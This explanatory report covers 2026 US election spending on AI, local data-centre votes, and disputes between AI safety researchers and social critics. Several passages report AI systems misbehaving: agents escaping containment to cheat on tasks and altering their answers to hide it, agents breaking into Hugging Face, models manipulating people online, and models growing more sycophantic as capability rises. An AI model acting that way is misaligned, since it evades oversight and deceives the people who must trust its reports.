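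Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence would be stricter than the conditional one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement and in the declaration. His reasons combine the two explanations of AI's dangers. He gives a technical reason, that the companies are losing control of the technology, and a political one, that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. A critic like Merchant might accept the political reason but still want Sanders to address wages.

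### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Critics of AI also had to decide whose money to take. Most election spending on AI in 2026 went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The biggest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. Two of the groups opposing it both want stronger rules but differ widely from each other.

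Public First is the safety movement's network. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its non-profit, Public First Action. The network also has separate super PACs for supporting Democrats and Republicans. According to the 6 November edition of Gage's guide to AI's factions, Anthropic gave the non-profit $40 million. An edition from about September called Anthropic the only disclosed donor and put its gift at $20 million, so the later figure may include a further gift.

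Guardrails Alliance began in June with money from technology workers, unions and parents. Constantin (2026) reports that the Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix founded it, and that it had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Gage's September edition lists only $742,000 for the group, perhaps because official filings lag behind pledges. It lists an OpenAI employee who gave $200,000 as the group's largest donor.

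Public First spends mostly to support candidates it likes, from either party, because it wants both parties to take responsibility for AI, while Guardrails spends mostly to oppose candidates whom the industry has helped. In October Guardrails' sister organisation, Guardrails Action, warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Another populist super PAC, Tomorrow Together, also attacks politicians friendly to the industry. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, runs it with Karthik Ganapathy.

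Anthropic's role makes an alliance between these groups awkward. Critics who mainly ask who holds power over AI would see a company that spends $40 million to influence who regulates it as part of the problem, even if it wants stricter rules. Public First could answer that Leading the Future has far more money than the teachers can match, and that refusing Anthropic's money would leave the industry's other donors unopposed. However, safety and populist groups spent more on candidates than Leading the Future and its allies did, $44.4 million against $27.9 million, according to Gage's November edition. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a higher total of $79 million from another tracker.

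Technology workers may have hurt Leading the Future more by pressuring their employers than by paying for advertisements. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after such pressure. That was about 20 times what Guardrails then planned to spend on its first general-election advertisements. Even so, Brockman and his wife, Anna, remained among Leading the Future's biggest donors.

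### The New York primary

The most expensive contest between the two sides was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, while Public First and its allies spent heavily to support him.

| Group | Spending, in Gage's September edition |
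|---|---|
| Public First's Democratic super PAC, for Bores | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back, for Bores | $3.4 million |
| Dream NYC, for Bores | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance, for Bores | $395,000 |
| Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, against Bores | $8.2 million |

Bores's supporters spent 2.6 times as much as Leading the Future, but he lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35. Gage adds that Michael Bloomberg put about $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, a former aide, without giving an AI-related reason. Fortune (2026) puts the AI companies' spending at $27 million, a little below Gage's $29.5 million. It quotes Lasher as saying in his victory speech, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you."

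The result was not a clear victory for the industry either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centres. An article republished by Encode AI quotes Dean Ball as saying it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Ball, a policy writer, had welcomed the defeat of SB 1047 and was about to join OpenAI.

Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, argued that the industry's attacks had helped Bores, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him close to winning. The attacks gave Bores publicity, but so did more than $21 million of spending in his favor, and the result can't show which mattered more.

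The primary also shows that a law on advanced models and a data centre moratorium can have different supporters. Guardrails and Public First both backed the candidate who had written the law, while the candidate whose position on data centres was closer to Sanders's won without their support. In other races the critics backed rival candidates. In a March primary in North Carolina, a super PAC led by Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat the Sanders-endorsed Nida Allam. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff, and won in November with Public First's support.

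### Eleven defeats in a Democratic year

Democrats won control of Congress in November, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Gage's post-election edition credits the AI Populists with going "11 for 11" because all six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost. The table shows the results Gage lists for these two groups, as well as for Public First and Leading the Future, but omits the safe seats that Leading the Future won.

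| Group and party | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, backing Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | None named |
| Public First, backing Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Leading the Future, backing Democrats | Jared Moskowitz | None named |
| Leading the Future, backing Republicans | None outside safe seats | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |
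| Guardrails Alliance, opposing Republicans | None | Jon Husted, Aaron Flint, Jay Feely, Laurie Buckhout |
| Guardrails Alliance, opposing a Democrat | None | Jimmy Gomez |
| Tomorrow Together, opposing Republicans | None | Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan |

The total of 11 counts Husted, a senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him, so they had ten targets between them. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the national swing to Democrats.

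The record proves little about whether the populists' money had any effect. If it had none, and each of the nine Republicans had an 80 per cent chance of losing anyway, the probability of all nine losing would be 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent, assuming the races were independent. With a 90 per cent chance each, it would be about 39 per cent. The true probability was probably higher in both cases, because the races were not independent: a national swing moves them all in the same direction.

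Party predicts the results in the table much better than any group's support does. Of the 15 Republicans in it, 14 lost, whether the industry or the safety movement had backed them. The only one who won was Ricketts in Nebraska, whose opponent was an independent. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat the Republican supported by Public First.

Republicans whom the populists had not targeted also lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists Senate defeats in Maine, Michigan and Iowa for candidates backed by a conservative pro-AI group. Good evidence of the populists' influence would be that their targets did worse than similar Republicans they left alone, but nobody has yet published such a comparison.

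The wave cannot explain the defeat of Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, by the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres. His defeat is the populists' best example, but left-wing challengers beat incumbents for many reasons, and Guardrails planned to spend its $1.2 million across three races. The Gomez, Flint and Feely races were all still too close to call on 4 November, so a modest amount of advertising could have mattered in any of them.

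A high win rate can mislead even without a wave election. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the journalist Molly White examines a boast by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. AI groups did something similar in the primaries. CNBC counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, and two of the others had yet to face voters. A group can easily look powerful by backing candidates who are sure to win, and in 2026 a group that wanted candidates to lose could get the same effect by opposing endangered Republicans.

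In *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Newsweek tried to connect the results to politicians' views on AI. It rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost as favourable to AI, based on their voting records and statements. This is weak evidence of a connection without the equivalent figure for Republicans who kept their seats, because most Republicans in competitive districts may have had similar ratings. Newsweek also found that the parties' average positions were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres.

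### Forty of 41 local votes

Local ballot measures are better evidence than candidate races of what voters think about data centres, because people vote on a proposal rather than a candidate with a party label. On 3 November data centres featured in 41 measures in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois, though Gage's November edition says "almost 20" for Ohio.

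The measures varied. Granville, Urbana and three other places in Ohio approved outright bans on data centres, while four more, including Defiance, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin will require voters' approval for any development that costs over $450 million. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory.

The towns were not a random sample, since measures are most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before the vote, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). But a Gallup survey in May also found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

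Data centres also became an issue in Senate races. Ohio's Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers", and Annie Andrews beat Graham in South Carolina after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's spending in support of Graham may have helped Andrews make her point. Gage puts that spending at $3.2 million, based on federal records, and Stan puts it at $4.8 million.

None of this shows how many of these voters would support a federal system for approving AI products or a ban on superintelligence. Trapnell reports that people worried about water, electricity, land and noise, all of which a developer could address without changing its models. Polling by the American Infrastructure Alliance found that 67 per cent of Ohioans viewed data centres unfavourably, but that opinion reversed when data centres promised to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and pay taxes.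 The industry and its unions commissioned the poll, so it deserves some suspicion. But if it is even partly right, developers could win over many of the neighbours by meeting Sanders's conditions on bills and union jobs. Safety campaigners would then lose those allies before Congress had agreed to any of his conditions on AI itself.

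## Conflicts with technical AI safety research

Safety campaigners can fall out with their allies over data centres or donations, but some critics object to AI safety research itself. Safety researchers train models to refuse harmful requests, test what models can do and study how they work inside. Few people oppose reliable machines, but the critics object to who defines safety, who pays for the research and how it burdens workers, users and smaller firms. A newer dispute is about whether AI systems might have interests of their own.

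### Whose idea of safety

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the technical agenda prevailing among companies and governments was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's dangers. Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that large companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and whoever set the agenda for that money would also decide which harms it addressed.

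Others think a wider definition makes the term "AI safety" useless. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who found it absurd to confuse the survival of civilisation with the diversity of people in generated images. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the wide definition, under which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, so research on bias would qualify. Solana could still ask which harms should get additional funding, since the definition doesn't rank them.

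The choice of definition affects laws as well as budgets. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, with the White House blueprint. The blueprint drew on conventional safety engineering, which reduces a product's risks to an acceptable level under normal use, and counted discrimination among those risks.

Some safety researchers have accepted part of the criticism. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting between safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* found significant overlap in the outcomes the two groups want and proposed studying AI systems together with the people who use them. Safety papers have also moved closer to ethics papers in subject,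 though the researchers still mostly co-author within their own field.

### Benchmarks that mostly measure ability

Safety researchers have also questioned their own measures of progress. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. If the benchmarks don't, a company can train a bigger model, get a better safety score and advertise an ordinary product improvement as safety research, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

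The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and reading. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings matched.

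For *n* models without ties, this rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90 per cent. The correlation ranges from −100 per cent for opposite rankings to 100 per cent for identical ones.

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues regard correlations below 40 per cent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

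| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, a common measure of alignment | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
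| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding prejudice when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The results partly vindicate the social critics. Benchmarks for alignment, the safety field's central concern, mostly tracked ability, while three common bias tests measured something other than ability. More capable models were also more sycophantic. This makes it more regrettable that OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before releasing an update the following spring that made its model flatter users.

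Bias tests can mislead too. BBQ, one such test, includes a set of questions whose answers are in the text, meant only for comparison. Scores on these questions had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. If a better model gives patients fewer false answers, patients are safer, whatever the company calls the improvement. But because companies will make models more accurate anyway, Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers would be more useful working on problems that greater ability leaves unchanged or makes worse.

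The low correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured 33 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about −10 to 65 per cent, and models from the same family are too alike to count as fully separate evidence. The high correlations are more reliable. All of these figures describe models from 2024, which were much weaker than today's, so researchers would need to repeat the calculation before drawing conclusions about current systems.

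Kroll and colleagues make the more basic objection that many technical methods confuse safety with better functionality and leave front-line developers and customers responsible for the rest. On their view, even a benchmark independent of ability would test only a component. A hospital could buy a model with an excellent score and give nurses no time to check its advice. But a developer choosing between two training methods still needs some way to compare them, which a study of hospital staffing would not provide.

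### Britain's institute drops bias from its remit

The British government has also changed what it means by safety. When Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent recalled. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

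Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, which suggests that it had done little on bias despite Sunak's promise. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* includes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, among those worried by the change. AI Now saw the government institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI, and it considers current models too vulnerable for such uses.

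Ten days after the announcement, a minister told Parliament that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government therefore still recognized the safety movement's main concern but had dropped one of the social critics' concerns. This is better evidence of displacement than the headline experiments could provide, because a public body lost part of its stated remit. But the government cited national security and economic growth as its reasons, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with the change.

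### Who pays the researchers

The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Critics of safety research often point to ties like this between companies, funders and the people who assess the technology. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the field as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and then publish on the forums where the group found its texts. Kroll and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that the community has settled on "a narrow set of technical solutions" and ignores work from outside.

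The largest funder of technical AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates how much the main funders give.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz's money |
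| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss non-profit that also invests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn's money |

By these estimates, Coefficient Giving's share of the total, including smaller funders, is nearly three-quarters in 2025 and about 56 per cent in 2026. The figures are rough and include some grants twice. If they are right, the field is becoming less dependent on one couple, but about a seventh of this year's money will come from a foundation whose wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's.

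A few people decide where AI safety funding goes. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving employee estimated that a new recruit would direct at least $30 million in the first year. A commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The employee replied that some organisations deliberately leave room for other donors, whose money is scarcer.

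The researchers defend their funding by saying that someone had to provide it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, and that most academics dismissed the subject until recently. Effective altruists took up the subject early, so their donors now dominate the field. Transformer's criticism of the field is more notable because Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

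Researchers quoted by Transformer compare studies of "scheming" AI with experiments 50 years ago in which scientists believed they had taught apes language. They warn that a small, overlapping group of authors may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Dan Hendrycks attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

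Companies influence research in the other direction. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher said that optimistic claims about AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. If this is typical, company papers probably understate the risks, while non-profits that depend on donors worried about extinction may overstate them.

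None of this proves any particular finding wrong. A stronger test would compare what researchers with different funders conclude about the same model, as medical researchers have done with drug trials.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio asked researchers at the leading AI companies to consider resigning. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because that work can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's claim that it must win because only it would use the technology morally.

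Bengio has a stake in this because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he told readers that it needed people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore still favours technical research, but wants researchers to do it where they don't answer to shareholders. Joe Benton had recently left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

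The main argument for staying is access, and Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources than the public". What they find can also help people who want to restrain the companies. Benton cites METR's investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence against the industry. Benton also relies on Anthropic's own assessment of incidents in which its models manipulated people online. In September, Bengio told governments in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that companies' agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had altered their answers to hide it, which someone who saw only the damage could hardly have known.

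But METR is an outside organisation, so the Hugging Face case is a better argument for giving outsiders access to the companies' systems and records than for working at the companies. If the law gave independent investigators that access, people who want to hold the companies to account would have less reason to take jobs there. Someone would still have to test each model during development, and if everyone who worried about safety resigned, people who worried less would do it.

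### "Not a safe AI company"

Critics from almost every faction joined in a more pointed attack on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but is racing to build it first, and uses its reputation for safety to appeal to investors, staff and the public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signatories as a rare coalition. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, though the share sale still raised over $81 billion.

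The signatories include Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, and Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild. Émile Torres signed alongside Max Tegmark and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. Torres regards Tegmark's and Verdon's movements as branches of the same ideology.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' charges that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, had lobbied to weaken safety bills, and in February had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. The last charge most damages the idea that a careful company can restrain itself, because a promise to pause matters most when rivals refuse to do so.

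The lobbying record is more mixed, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and pays for much of the safety movement's election campaigning. Anthropic's defenders can argue that a frontier AI company can study dangerous models and make a case for regulation that politicians will take seriously. This is the argument from access again, and its strength depends on what findings the company publishes and what laws it helps to pass.

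The statement mainly accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy. It says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for portraying itself as a safety company. It does not say that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its rivals' models. A company that made no promises about safety would avoid much of this criticism without being any safer.

### The people who rate the answers

Training a model on human feedback and building safety filters both require human labour. For a filter, people have to label violent or sexual text before software can learn to recognise it. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had done this labelling for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, for less than $2 an hour after tax. Those it interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. The filter protected ChatGPT's users, but making it harmed workers, and benchmarks of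 its accuracy would not have measured that harm.

Safety researchers have reduced their reliance on human raters. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles. Ren and colleagues note that human ratings will be inadequate for systems whose work people cannot fully understand. Automated rating spares people some of the worst material, but it also removes paid work and does not help those already hurt, who need treatment and compensation. The bargaining rights the AFL-CIO demands would not help a contractor's employee in Nairobi unless American companies had to apply similar standards to their suppliers.

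The laboratories also plan to automate their own research. According to the Coefficient Giving post, many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to take over all AI research within a year or two, and then thousands of other jobs. Safety campaigners fear that AI would then improve faster than people could check it, and unions fear job losses, so both have reason to want slower automation.

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, though both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. A laboratory could argue that automated researchers would also speed up safety work, but automating its research would give it less reason to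 respond to its employees, who can put pressure on it only while it needs them.

### Reading users' conversations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument about phishing raises a privacy problem. If a model cannot tell a criminal's email from an honest one, the provider has to look at the context, such as the user's other requests. Relying on safeguards around a model's use rather than in the model itself therefore gives companies a reason to monitor their users.

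Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, and a company's detector catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 million conversations, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged conversations would involve serious misuse. If staff reviewed them all, they would read about 100,000 harmless conversations, some of them about illness, debt or marriage. If the company instead suspended accounts automatically, it would, like the Dutch tax office, be treating a risk score as a reason to act against people who have done nothing wrong.

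Better software can reduce the intrusion. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a model to summarise and group conversations, so analysts see patterns without reading what individuals wrote. This works well for learning that a new kind of fraud is spreading. But to stop the person committing it, the company has to identify the account responsible and sometimes decide whether to tell the police.

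Safety proposals also extend to hardware. Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants certified data centres and controls built into chips. Checking a chip's location mostly reveals where a company keeps its computers. Identity checks on people who rent computing power reveal more, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to SB 1047 partly for that reason.

A narrower rule could cover only customers who buy enough computing power to train one of the largest models, which few individuals do. But if better methods let people build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the authorities would have to keep lowering the threshold and checking more customers. The privacy groups' worry about gradual expansion is therefore reasonable even if the original rule is modest.

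### Licences and closed models

Some safety researchers want governments to license the most advanced models, and many want companies to keep secret the models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Critics such as Mozilla fear that these restrictions would entrench the largest companies. Licensing that cost a firm $5 million a year would take 10 per cent of its revenue if that revenue were $50 million, but only 0.05 per cent if it were $10 billion.

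Legislators can address much of this objection by exempting smaller developers, as the state laws on frontier models do. The technology itself also costs far more than any likely licence fee. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, which no university computer science department could afford. Licensing would therefore add little to the existing concentration among frontier developers.

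Keeping weights secret affects more people, because start-ups and academics who could never train such a model could still adapt or study a published one. Safety researchers reply that nobody can recall published weights after discovering a danger. This is a strong reason for caution with a model that could help someone build a weapon, but a weak reason to keep every model closed.

Secrecy also hampers safety research. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many of his colleagues feel they must work in industry to study the best models. Companies could give approved outsiders access without publishing the weights, but if they chose the outsiders themselves, they could exclude their critics. A public body would be a better judge of who qualifies.

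The statement against Anthropic obscures this dispute. It accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and its signatories include both Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and campaigners who want much stricter control of AI. Wolf may be objecting to rules that burden open developers, while the Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic weakened safety bills. Both can object to the company's lobbying, but they would probably want opposite changes to the next bill.

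### The welfare of AI systems

The Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes legal personhood for AI and says that developers should not design systems that would deserve it. Researchers on *model welfare* are investigating whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Some funders of AI safety also fund this research. Longview has a Digital Minds Fund, according to the funder bulletin, and Macroscopic includes AI welfare in its safety work.

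Critics have practical reasons to distrust research on whether AI systems can suffer. Talk of a suffering chatbot makes the product sound more impressive and could draw sympathy away from the people who label its training data. If the law recognised an AI system as a person, a company might try to blame it for harm the company had caused. Supporters reply that people have often been wrong about who can suffer, and that a mistake about AI suffering would be very large because companies can copy these systems millions of times.

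Much of the disagreement comes from treating welfare and legal personhood as the same thing. Corporations are legal persons, though nobody thinks they feel pain, and cruelty laws protect animals without making them legal persons. Someone could therefore want companies to avoid distressing their models, in case distress is possible, and still oppose letting a model own property or be held liable for its maker's negligence.

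The declaration's rule on design may even require research on model welfare. To avoid building a system that deserves personhood, developers need to know what would make a system deserve it, which is one of the questions this research tries to answer. A religious signatory who believes only humans can be persons may think the answer is obvious, but an engineer would still need to know which designs the rule forbids.

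A real conflict would arise if researchers found that an existing system probably had morally important interests, because the declaration demands a reliable off-switch and using it might harm the system. Current evidence is far from settling whether any system has such interests. A model trained on human writing can describe feelings it does not have, and its developer can train it to claim or deny them, so its own reports are weak evidence. The warning from the ape-language experiments also applies here.

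For now, some precautions have almost no downside. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models had welfare to protect. This does not weaken human control, since the user can start another conversation. Limits on retraining a model or shutting it down would be much harder to reconcile with safety, and would need far better evidence of model welfare.

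### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

Some work would be useful whichever explanation of AI's harms is right. Independent audits, which Illinois will soon require of large developers, can cover both bias and dangerous capabilities. Coefficient Giving's staff want to fund more specialised auditors and a credible scorecard of AI companies.

Auditors' independence is harder to secure. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading laboratories, and METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving and Longview. Such experience is useful, and no one has shown that it has distorted METR's findings. But an auditor that relies on company fees may hesitate to offend the companies, and one that relies on donors worried about catastrophe may neglect bias. A levy on AI companies could fund audits and avoid both problems if a regulator chose the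 auditor and decided what to examine.

Incident reports would help people outside the companies judge how often things go wrong. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, describes an October letter that also asked for AI breaches to be made public, after several serious security incidents. A reporting system designed around such breaches would miss a biased hiring tool that rejected thousands of people. Regulators could require reports of both, on one form that records what the model did, how the organisation was using it and who was hurt. These reports would also give researchers a better source than news stories, which were the basis for much of the count of harms to children.

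Whistleblowers can reveal what companies leave out of their reports. The former employee who described OpenAI's review of research papers to Transformer asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, and the people who label data and rate answers often work for contractors. These workers may be among the first to notice that a model has begun giving dangerous answers, and they also know how the work is affecting them.
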